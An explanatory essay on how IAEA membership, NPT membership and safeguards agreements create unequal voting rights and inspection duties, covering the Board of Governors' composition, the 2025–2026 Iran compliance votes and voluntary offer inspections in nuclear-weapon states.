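# Unequal Membership and Unequal Obligations in International Verification Regimes

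## What are safeguards, and who belongs to what?

Safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Much of its inspection work comes from a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, five states keep nuclear weapons but undertake to work towards giving them up, and every other state that joins promises not to acquire any. The NPT has no inspectors of its own and relies on the IAEA's.

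In mid-2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most put all of their civilian nuclear material under safeguards, while a few submit only named plants. Some states that never joined the NPT help govern the IAEA. An international agreement on artificial intelligence that relied on inspection would also have to settle who votes, whom inspectors visit and on what terms. It could draw on nearly seventy years of nuclear safeguards in which states have had unequal rights and obligations.

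### From a declaration to the Security Council

Verification begins with a state declaring what it has. Inspectors check the declaration, the IAEA's secretariat (its permanent staff) reports any problems to the Board of Governors, the Board judges them, and the UN Security Council may then act.

The declaration is mostly bookkeeping. The IAEA's 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), illustrate the routine. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit) explains that the Agency still uses these rules in states outside the NPT. A state gives the Agency design information for each plant, and keeps accounting records of the material and operating records of the plant for at least two years. It regularly reports what material came in, what went out, what remains and where it is. If more material goes missing than normal operating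 losses would explain, the state must report this without delay.

Inspectors then audit the books and verify the amounts. The 1968 rules require the Agency to keep the number, duration and intensity of inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow. So an ordinary inspection tests a declaration, and inspectors can test little without one. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, for example, Iran stopped reporting on the damaged sites and kept inspectors out. The IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran in January 2026 that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran answered that the attacks had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

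Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out the later steps. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the secretariat and must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and decides most questions by simple majority. When it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board itself can only cut off IAEA assistance, ask for supplied material back, and recommend that the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Binding sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China each hold a veto.

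Iran has been through this sequence twice, with different outcomes. The Board reported it in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the more recent case, the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, chiefly over uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Reporting that breach to the Council required a second resolution, according to Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). The Board passed that resolution fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight states abstained. The remaining member did not vote because it was behind on its dues, diplomats told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News,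 *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

Accounts differ on the basis for the September vote. The Arms Control Association dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and links it to the bombed sites, while Reuters and ABC News date it to June 2025 and link it to the uranium traces. Both may be right, since the draft resolution also asked the Director General to send the Council several earlier resolutions. The Arms Control Association and ABC News think the Council is unlikely to act against Iran, because Russia and China hold vetoes.

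Article XII says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, which reads like an automatic step, but in practice the report was delayed because governments had to draft a text and find a majority for it. States decide what to do about the facts inspectors supply, and some of those states are not themselves bound by the obligations they are judging.

### Three separate legal acts

That can happen because joining the IAEA, joining the NPT and concluding a safeguards agreement are three different things.

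A state joins the IAEA by accepting its Statute. The founding members signed within ninety days of the Statute's opening for signature in October 1956, and later applicants need a recommendation from the Board and the approval of the General Conference. Members vote in the General Conference, pay dues and can be chosen for a Board seat. Membership alone does not subject a state to inspections. Under Article III, the Agency applies safeguards to projects that it supplies or supervises, and otherwise only when a state, or the parties to a nuclear deal, ask for them.

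A state joins the NPT by ratifying or acceding to it, but this does not make it a member of the IAEA. Article III of the treaty obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency. Regional treaties can create the same duty. All five treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones require comprehensive safeguards agreements, as the *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) explains, and the Central Asian treaty also requires an Additional Protocol.

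A safeguards agreement is a contract between a state and the Agency, and the Board has to approve it. Until it enters into force, inspectors have no rights in the country, whatever the state has promised elsewhere. That can take decades. The Board approved an agreement for Equatorial Guinea in 1986, but it was still not in force in May 2024, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' updated list in *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021). In mid-2025, three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (June 2026), which appears to leave only Equatorial Guinea.

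Five states show how the three acts can combine.

| State | IAEA | NPT | Safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member since 1957 | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state | Voluntary offer, since 1980 |
| Japan | Member since 1957 | Party, as a non-nuclear-weapon state | Comprehensive, since 1977 |
| India | Member since 1957 | Non-party | Item-specific; several, the latest from 2009 |
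| Israel | Member since 1957 | Non-party | Item-specific, since 1975 |
| North Korea | Non-member; left in 1994 | Disputed; announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Comprehensive, since 1992; in force according to the IAEA, which North Korea denies |

The membership column matches the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), dated 24 November 2026. Reuters reported the same NPT membership in September 2026, and Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation (2026) reported it for the end of 2025. The agreement dates are the oldest information here. They come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies list as of May 2024, though the IAEA reported the same types of agreement for the United States, India and Israel at the end of that year.

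North Korea tried to leave all three arrangements, with different results. Its withdrawal from the IAEA in June 1994 is undisputed. The Agency held that leaving did not affect the safeguards agreement, while North Korea claimed a "special position" in which it no longer had to let inspectors work. In 2003 it announced that it was also leaving the NPT. The treaty's parties have never agreed on whether it succeeded, so the usual count of 191 parties includes it. In Resolution 1718 of 2006, the Security Council demanded that North Korea observe both the NPT's obligations and its safeguards agreement. Inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. Cambodia is a less contentious example of IAEA membership being separate from safeguards obligations. It left the IAEA in 2003 and rejoined in 2009, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement still dates from 1999.

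India and Israel have a vote in the IAEA but no obligations under the NPT. Andorra and Bhutan are in the opposite position. They are NPT parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, but they are not IAEA members, so they accept the agency's safeguards without having a vote in it.

### Two classes of state and five kinds of document

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's position), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

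Nothing that happened after 1966 can change a state's class. Hiroshima Prefecture notes that India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998 and openly say they have them, while Israel neither confirms nor denies the arsenal it is widely believed to have. Under the treaty's present wording, all three would have to disarm and join as non-nuclear-weapon states, like Japan and Brazil. The five states that do qualify as nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. The NPT did not give them those seats, but holding them lets each of the five block action at the last step of the verification sequence.

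Five kinds of document carry most of the differences in what states owe:

- A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
- Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect.
- An item-specific agreement covers only named facilities, material or equipment, and is the type in use outside the NPT.
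- The Additional Protocol is an optional supplement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.
- A small quantities protocol suspends many safeguards procedures for a state with very little nuclear material.

### Three inequalities

It is easy to run the resulting inequalities together, and they have different causes.

A state can vote on whether others are keeping a commitment it has not made itself. India was on the Board in 2023–2024, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, and could vote on whether other states were keeping agreements that the NPT requires of them but not of India. This is partly because the Statute is more than a decade older than the treaty. Under the Statute, members lose their vote automatically only for arrears, when these reach two years' contributions, and the General Conference can make an exception. A member that persistently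 violates a safeguards agreement keeps its vote unless the Board recommends suspension and two-thirds of the Conference agree.

Obligations can also differ between classes of member within the same treaty. The United States and Japan are both parties to the NPT, but only Japan has to accept safeguards on all of its peaceful nuclear material. The treaty's text creates this difference, and every state that joined accepted it, even if reluctantly.

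States in the same class can also have different agreements. Japan and Brazil are both non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive agreements, but Japan has had an Additional Protocol in force since 1999, while Brazil had not signed one by May 2024. IAEA figures for mid-2025 imply that 183 states had comprehensive agreements, 138 with the protocol and 45 without it. The treaty does not distinguish between these two groups. The protocol is optional, and governments have chosen differently.

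Distinguishing these inequalities matters because a remedy for one can miss another or make it worse. A rule that only NPT parties may vote on NPT cases would address India's position but not the gap between the United States and Japan. Making the Additional Protocol compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states would make their obligations more equal to one another, but would widen the gap between them and the five nuclear-weapon states.

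None of this is unfair merely because it is unequal. A country with a few grams of nuclear material in a hospital poses a different risk from one with an enrichment plant, and identical inspection schedules would either waste effort at the hospital or miss something at the plant. The IAEA aims its heaviest verification at the routes by which a state could get weapon material soonest, and argues that setting its goals this way allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". Although the IAEA is describing its own method, the principle seems sound, but it covers only differences that follow from what a state could technically do.

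The NPT divides its members into two classes according to whether they had tested a bomb by the end of 1966. The five that had are favoured, though they have the most weapons expertise. The division may still have been worth making if the five would have stayed out of a treaty without it. Whether an unequal rule does harm depends on its effects, such as whether it leaves material unchecked or leads governments to refuse new obligations because others escape the old ones.

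## Who sits on the board that judges compliance?

The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, 13 of the Board's 35 members are designated and 22 are elected, and neither method depends on whether a state has joined the NPT.

### How Article VI fills the seats

Each year, at least sixty days before the General Conference meets, the outgoing Board designates part of its successor. Under the current text, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, it first picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing raw materials such as natural uranium. It then goes through eight listed geographical areas and adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. In practice this adds three states, for a total of 13. Designated members serve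 for one year and can be chosen again.

The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, mostly by area.

| Area | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |
| Shared by the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East | 1 |
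| Shared by Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

A state that holds one of the twenty seats tied to a single area cannot win it again for the following term. The states in each area usually agree among themselves whose turn it is, so a candidate needs their backing before the Conference votes.

Designated members do not have to wait their turn in this way. Noah Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history of the Board's composition based on the IAEA's archives, shows that there has never been an agreed measure of "most advanced". An expert group that the Board set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The sitting Board therefore decides which states are advanced, and it has tended to choose the same ones. Nine countries appear in each of Mayhew's lists of designated members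 for 1957, 1963 and 1973: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. In 1969 the United States described the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members".

### Why states outside the NPT can sit

India was one of the twelve states that negotiated the draft Statute in 1956. Its delegation was the first to suggest dividing the world into eight regions, one of them South Asia, and India held the designated seat for that region on the first Board in 1957. Pakistan won an elected seat the same year. Both states joined the Board before the NPT existed.

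The Statute's age is only part of the explanation, because the Agency's members have amended Article VI since the NPT was written. In 1968 a UN conference of non-nuclear-weapon states asked for a review of the Board's composition in light of the Agency's new responsibilities under the treaty. The Board spent two years on this, and five rival proposals reached the General Conference in 1970. They differed over the number of seats and their division among regions, but none made NPT membership a condition for a seat. Such a condition would have been hard to apply then, because the treaty had been in force for about half a year and many governments had not yet joined.

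Some states did want the treaty's categories to count, but in favor of the nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued in 1969 that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) wanted to reserve four seats for the nuclear-weapon states other than China. Both ideas would have rewarded states for having weapons, whatever safeguards they accepted. The Conference instead enlarged the Board from 25 members to 34, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions, and kept technology and geography as the criteria. India and Pakistan both sat on the enlarged Board in 1973, three years after the NPT entered into force. Two later amendments, in 1984 and 1999, also left the criteria unchanged.

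A state outside the treaty can even chair the Board. Pakistan did so from September 2010, after the Middle East and South Asia group nominated it. Western diplomats indicated that they did not think the choice ideal, Reuters reported, but no one opposed it, and the Board approved Pakistan by acclamation. The post rotates among the regions every year. The chair runs debates and helps members reach consensus, but cannot decide policy alone.

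### How non-parties have voted on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board passed a resolution finding Iran non-compliant, its first such finding in nearly two decades, as Sanaa Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026). The resolution concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

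A year later, on 10 June 2026, the Board adopted another resolution demanding that Iran account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors into its nuclear sites. Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press (AP) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) that 21 members voted for it, Russia, China and Niger voted against, ten abstained, and one could not vote because of unpaid dues. The AP noted that the resolution did not include a referral to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report both resolutions to the Council.

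India and Pakistan were both on the 2025–2026 Board. The September vote took place behind closed doors, and the diplomats who described it to reporters named only the three opponents, the same as in June. Neither India nor Pakistan was among them, so each must have voted in favour or abstained, unless it was the member in arrears. The same reasoning applies to the June 2026 vote and to a November 2025 vote that ended 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. China, Niger and Russia were the opponents in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

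Pakistan probably abstained in the Board's September vote. Eight days later, it abstained in a Security Council vote on a panel dealing with sanctions on Iran, and its envoy called for dialogue while backing the IAEA's role, according to Geo News' *Pakistan abstains from UNSC vote on Iran sanctions panel* (2026). This is not strong evidence of how Pakistan voted on the Board, because the Security Council is a different body and was voting on a different question.

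India voted against Iran in 2005, 2006 and 2009, the Indian newspaper The Tribune recalled in June 2022, when India and Pakistan abstained on a resolution criticising Iran over uranium traces. The 2006 vote sent Iran to the Security Council for the first time, and India sided with the United States, Britain, France and Germany, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Votes Against UNHRC Resolution On Iran, Cites Politicisation*. India was then seeking the nuclear trade exemption it obtained in 2008, which gave it a reason to stay close to Washington. It was outside the treaty in both 2006 and 2022, yet it moved from supporting such resolutions to abstaining, so its foreign policy looks like a better guide to its votes than its absence from the treaty.

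The recent margins were also too wide for either state's vote to change the outcome. If India and Pakistan both supported the September resolution, it would still have passed by 21 to 5 had they voted against it. All three states that opposed it are parties to the NPT, so membership of the treaty did not make these governments willing to enforce it.

Iran did complain about who was judging it, but its complaint was about the United States rather than India or Pakistan. In remarks that Rudaw reported after the September vote, Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said, "Those who threaten our infrastructure and civilization possess no standing to judge." The United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants and then co-sponsored the resolution about them with Britain, France and Germany. The involvement of the United States, an NPT party with a stake in the outcome, gave Iran a stronger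 grievance than India's or Pakistan's presence did.

### Members that no regional group admits

Some IAEA members pay dues and can vote in the General Conference but cannot win an elected seat on the Board, because no regional group has accepted them. Diplomats call them "arealess". There were 12 in September 2026, according to a summary of Mayhew's study published by his employer, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). A list that Kazakhstan circulated in 2023 had 17.

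A state can be left outside every area because Article VI distributes elected seats among areas but does not assign countries to them. The IAEA's secretariat has no power to do so, and groups don't have to admit anyone or follow geography. The Statute's wording might still allow the Board to designate such a state as one of the ten most advanced, but the Board's chairman in 1997 regarded it as ineligible for any Board seat. He thought this contrary to Article IV, which bases the Agency on the "sovereign equality of all its members".

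Most of the 17 states on the 2023 list were small or had little nuclear industry, among them Fiji, Samoa, Nepal and Laos. Nearly all were NPT parties, so they had accepted the duties that the Board enforces but could not be elected to it. India and Pakistan, which had refused those duties, sat on the Board regularly.

Israel is the only state on the list that is also outside the NPT. It was a founding member of the IAEA but has never had a Board seat. Ephraim Asculai's *The IAEA and Israel* (2009), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that this is because the other states of the Middle East and South Asia, including India and Pakistan, do not accept it in their group. In 1998 Kuwait wrote for the Arab members that they could accept any solution to the seat question that did not place Israel in their area before a comprehensive peace in the Middle East. In 1996 Morocco's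 ambassador compared Israel with South Africa, which the African group shut out under apartheid and later readmitted. South Africa still held a designated seat in 1973, however, because the outgoing Board, not the regional groups, chooses designated members.

According to Asculai, this exclusion also affected negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s. Israel opposed making the IAEA the treaty's host because of the exclusion, and it got its way. The treaty has its own organisation, and its text assures Israel of a place. This is one Israeli analyst's account, and other states may have had their own reasons for wanting a separate body.

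Kazakhstan got into the Far East group by challenging its rotation of seats. In 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. Just before the 2025 Conference, it announced that it would stand for a Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was supposed to be. A contested election would have upset the rotation on which all the groups depend, and some members feared that the dispute would disrupt the whole meeting. Within days, negotiators worked out a deal on the floor of the hall. The Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board met in November, and Kazakhstan then joined.

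Milder remedies have achieved little. In 2023 the Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to show "appropriate flexibility". Sympathetic states then suggested that a group that left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats, one time only, to a state without an area. They also proposed assigning each of the 17 states to an area, with seven Pacific and South East Asian states going to their own area and Israel to Western Europe. Neither suggestion won enough support.

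### A seat without a vote

The Board once tried to make up for exclusion by offering participation without a vote. The Statute left three elected seats without a fixed region. South Africa later said that the states that drafted it had informally promised one of these seats to Africa and the Middle East, though some governments denied any such commitment. Morocco stood for one of the seats in the first election, in 1957, and lost. In 1961 the Conference approved an amendment guaranteeing Africa and the Middle East three elected seats but then failed to elect the African candidate for the coming term, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly".

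As a stopgap, Britain proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work with every right of a member except the vote. A few members called this "second-class membership", but none voted against it. The Board's chairman invited Ghana and Tunisia in February 1962, and they began attending that autumn, after another Conference had elected no African state. The amendment came into force in February 1963, and at the next election Congo and Morocco won full seats.

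The arrangement was tolerable partly because it was brief. Ghana and Tunisia could speak while they waited for a reform that most members had already approved. Today's arealess states are also waiting for an approved reform, but theirs is more than 25 years old.

### The amendment that never took effect

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board from 35 members to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected. Pressure for this had been building since 1977, mainly from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. In 1983 Egypt made the case numerically, comparing the size of the Board with that of the membership. The table below adds figures for 2025, with the total membership inferred from the number of acceptances the amendment needs.

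| Year | IAEA members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 2025 | about 180 | 35 | 19% |
| 2025, had the amendment been in force | about 180 | 43 | 24% |

So the enlargement would recover only about a third of the ground lost since 1973.

Before the amendment can take effect, two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. Every three states that join the Agency raise the target by two, so new members narrow the gap only if more than two-thirds of them accept the amendment. The target rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an average of about 1.3 a year. Eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. If both trends continue, the gap will widen slightly each year.

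The second condition may be even harder to meet. The Board must adopt a list assigning every member state to an area, and the Conference must confirm it, each by ninety per cent of those present and voting. If everyone voted, four states could block the list in the Board and 19 in the Conference. The threshold was originally two-thirds. Slovenia proposed the higher figure in June 1999, along with a rule that any later change to the list must have consensus within the areas it affects. Arab states had sought essentially these protections to keep Israel out of their area. Without them, the amendment might never have reached a vote, but they also allowed a small minority to stop it later.

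No such list officially exists. When Mayhew asked governments whether there was at least a draft, some said that even having one would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several. Most of the 12 members that belong to no area have yet to accept the amendment, although they have the most to gain from it. Other members now argue that the 1999 text is out of date and that negotiators should start again.

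It might seem that an objective formula could have avoided all this. An informal working group tried six of them in 1988, and distributed seats according to:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of uranium and other source material
- financial contributions to the Agency.

The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". Members had argued about this for years. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted equal thirds for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In 1977 the United States wanted technical advancement and financial support to count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be absurd if the regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard, and Bangladesh remarked that the Americans had discovered a new definition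 of geographical distribution. Each criterion suited the state that proposed it, so choosing one meant choosing who would gain. None of the six formulas of 1988 took account of the safeguards a state accepted.

The only practical result of the 1988 exercise was that the Board opened its committees on technical assistance and the budget to states without a seat on the Board. It could do that on its own authority, but changing the Board's membership required an amendment.

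Amendments can move quickly when the membership agrees. In 1984, seven years into the dispute over elected seats, the Board recommended "unanimously and even without any discussion" adding one more designated seat to make room for China, which had just joined the Agency. The amendment did not enter into force until 1990, but China took its seat in 1984. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after agreeing to a new designated one.

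### Should a non-party judge a treaty it refused?

The usual argument for giving India and Pakistan seats begins with expertise. The founders wanted states with advanced nuclear programmes to take a direct part in running the Agency, and India has been in that category since 1957. Expertise is a good reason to consult a country about reactors or safety standards, but it matters less in a compliance case, where inspectors provide the technical findings.

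A better argument for India's seat is that judging NPT compliance is only part of the Board's work. The Board also sets the Agency's budget, appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval, oversees technical assistance and approves safeguards agreements of every type, including the item-specific agreements used outside the NPT. India has civilian plants under IAEA inspection and has an interest in how the Agency is run. But this is a stronger reason to give India a seat than to let it vote in every compliance case.

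The non-parties also have a legal argument in their favour. According to the draft text of June 2025 quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations*, Iran's conduct "constitutes non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". That agreement is a contract between Iran and the IAEA, and India, as a member of the IAEA, helps decide whether Iran has kept it. The argument is correct but incomplete. Iran has a comprehensive agreement only because the NPT required one, and India does not have one because it stayed out of the treaty.

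Inclusion may be the strongest reason. A state without a seat has less stake in keeping the institution working and less to lose by bypassing it, as Israel appears to have done over the test-ban treaty. Spain made the general point in 1987, saying that states which had made progress in nuclear energy wanted more responsibility and that it might "even be dangerous to ignore that wish".

These arguments face an objection about reciprocity. A government that might one day face the same inspections has reason to want a standard strict enough to catch others and fair enough to accept for itself. India and Pakistan can vote for a demanding reading of comprehensive safeguards knowing that it will never apply to their own programmes, or for a lenient one as a favour to a friendly state. The drafters of Article VI did not weigh this problem, because the duties did not yet exist. As the Philippines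 observed in 1977, the Board's designers could not have known how large the NPT and its safeguards would become.

The objection is sound in principle, but there is little sign of harm so far. India's known votes on Iran were either with the majority or abstentions, and neither India nor Pakistan could have changed the result in September 2026. Non-parties might do more harm in a closer vote, or in the private bargaining over a text beforehand, which leaves no public tally. On present evidence, the states without a regional group have the stronger complaint, because they have been excluded for decades, while the harm from non-parties' votes remains mostly hypothetical.

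A narrower rule could let non-parties keep their seats but not vote on cases that arise from the NPT. Ghana and Tunisia provide a precedent of sorts for sitting without a vote. Writing the rule into the Statute would require the same two-thirds acceptance that the 1999 amendment has not received, and India and Pakistan could reasonably ask why it should apply only to them. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China also sit on the Board and vote on whether states have kept their comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the NPT does not require those five to have such agreements either.

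## Why are nuclear-weapon states inspected less than others?

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, because the two classes of state exchanged different promises. The five promised not to spread their weapons and to negotiate towards giving them up, and no inspectorate checks either promise.

### What each class promised

Five articles of the treaty carry most of the exchange.

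| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | May export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | The same export rule, plus IAEA safeguards on all their own nuclear material in peaceful use |
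| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and must help others to do so | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but it bars them from helping to make such weapons only when the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States and Britain have therefore been free to keep cooperating on warheads, as they have since 1958.

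Article III's inspections are necessary because Article IV gives states a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Governments still argue about how far that right extends. In July 2025, after the attacks on its nuclear plants, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. One of its conditions for resuming cooperation was recognition of a right under Article IV to enrich uranium, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

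Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith, but only states with nuclear weapons have any to give up. It sets no deadline and names no body to judge whether negotiations are in good faith. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that parties must also conclude the negotiations, but its advisory opinions are not binding. So the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a non-nuclear-weapon state to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement, while a nuclear-weapon state that neglects Article VI faces criticism at a review conference every five years.

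### Why the classes are so hard to change

Under Article VIII of the NPT, any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. Adopting the amendment takes a majority of all parties, or 96 of 191, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The amendment enters into force only after a majority of parties, again including all of these states, have ratified it.

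Each of the five can therefore block any change to the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, or any new duty to accept inspections, by voting no or not ratifying. On the 2025–2026 Board, 28 non-nuclear-weapon states would also have had a veto, but India and Pakistan would not, because they are not parties to the NPT. No amendment to the treaty has ever passed.

The non-nuclear-weapon states had one opportunity to reopen the exchange without relying on Article VIII. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, after which a simple majority of parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let the non-nuclear-weapon states ask at each renewal what the five nuclear-weapon states had done about disarmament. In 1995 the parties instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

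In return they got a stronger review process, built around what BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) calls "permanence with accountability". They also got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and a list of disarmament goals, including a nuclear test ban by 1996 and early negotiations to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and there is still no treaty on production. The extension, by contrast, took effect at once and cannot lapse. A dissatisfied state can still leave the NPT on three months' notice, but threatening to leave is drastic for a government that mainly wants the five to disarm faster.

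### An offer to reassure West Germany and Japan

Today's inspections in the nuclear-weapon states began as a response to a commercial complaint. While the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries feared that inspection would burden their companies but not their American and British competitors. Inspectors would count material and go through records, might interrupt production, and could see processes that a company wanted to keep secret.

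On 2 December 1967, seven months before the NPT opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson promised to let the IAEA apply safeguards in the United States too, except at sites with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar promise two days later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, has said in one account that the purpose of the resulting US agreement was to encourage non-nuclear-weapon states to sign the NPT, and in another that it was to demonstrate that safeguards would not put other countries' plants at an economic disadvantage to American ones.

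West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, when the United States had only promised to accept inspections. The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1977 and brought it into force in 1980. It is hard to say how much the promise influenced the two countries, since both also cared about American protection, and West Germany cared about the role of Europe's own inspectorate.

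The other three states made their offers later, and the bargain of the 1960s does not explain them well. France and China concluded their agreements before they joined the NPT in 1992. When China announced its offer in 1985, it was the only one of the five that had not submitted any civilian plants to safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The Soviet Union had received its first inspection shortly before. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the offer as part of its support for non-proliferation, but China may also have found it embarrassing to be the last of the five to hold out.

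### How a voluntary offer works

Under a voluntary offer agreement, the IAEA need not inspect any of the facilities that the state lists.

The US government reviews civilian sites and lists those without direct national security significance. It can add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". According to the NRC's page *IAEA Safeguards*, last updated in December 2020, the list had grown to nearly 300 facilities, and the IAEA had selected about 20 of them for inspection since 1980.

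When the IAEA selects a plant, the NRC notifies the operator, who fills in a questionnaire describing the building and how material moves through it. The operator, the government and the IAEA negotiate the details, which the IAEA records in a document for that plant. The IAEA normally tells the State Department before it visits, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors. The government can shield anything it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way.

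Inspections in Japan follow much the same routine. But unlike Japan, nuclear-weapon states can decide which civilian plants are eligible for inspection and take plants off the list. They can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, and Britain, for example, sends the IAEA a yearly report on withdrawals.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that safeguarded material in "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states had remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. It drew no conclusion about the rest of their civilian material. For 2019, it reported no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*. The IAEA did not include China in that statement, which suggests that China had withdrawn some material, as its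 agreement permits.

### Ten facilities in five countries

The right-hand columns below show how many facilities were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2024. The figures are the IAEA's, as reported by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

| State | What it has opened to the IAEA | Facilities in 2024 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly 300 facilities (2020) | 1 | Storage |
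| France | 17 facilities (2024) | 3 | Fuel fabrication, reprocessing, enrichment |
| Britain | All civilian facilities, with national security exceptions | 3 | Enrichment, two storage |
| China | "Some" facilities; number not given | 2 | Power reactor, enrichment |
| Russia | Number not given | 1 | Storage |

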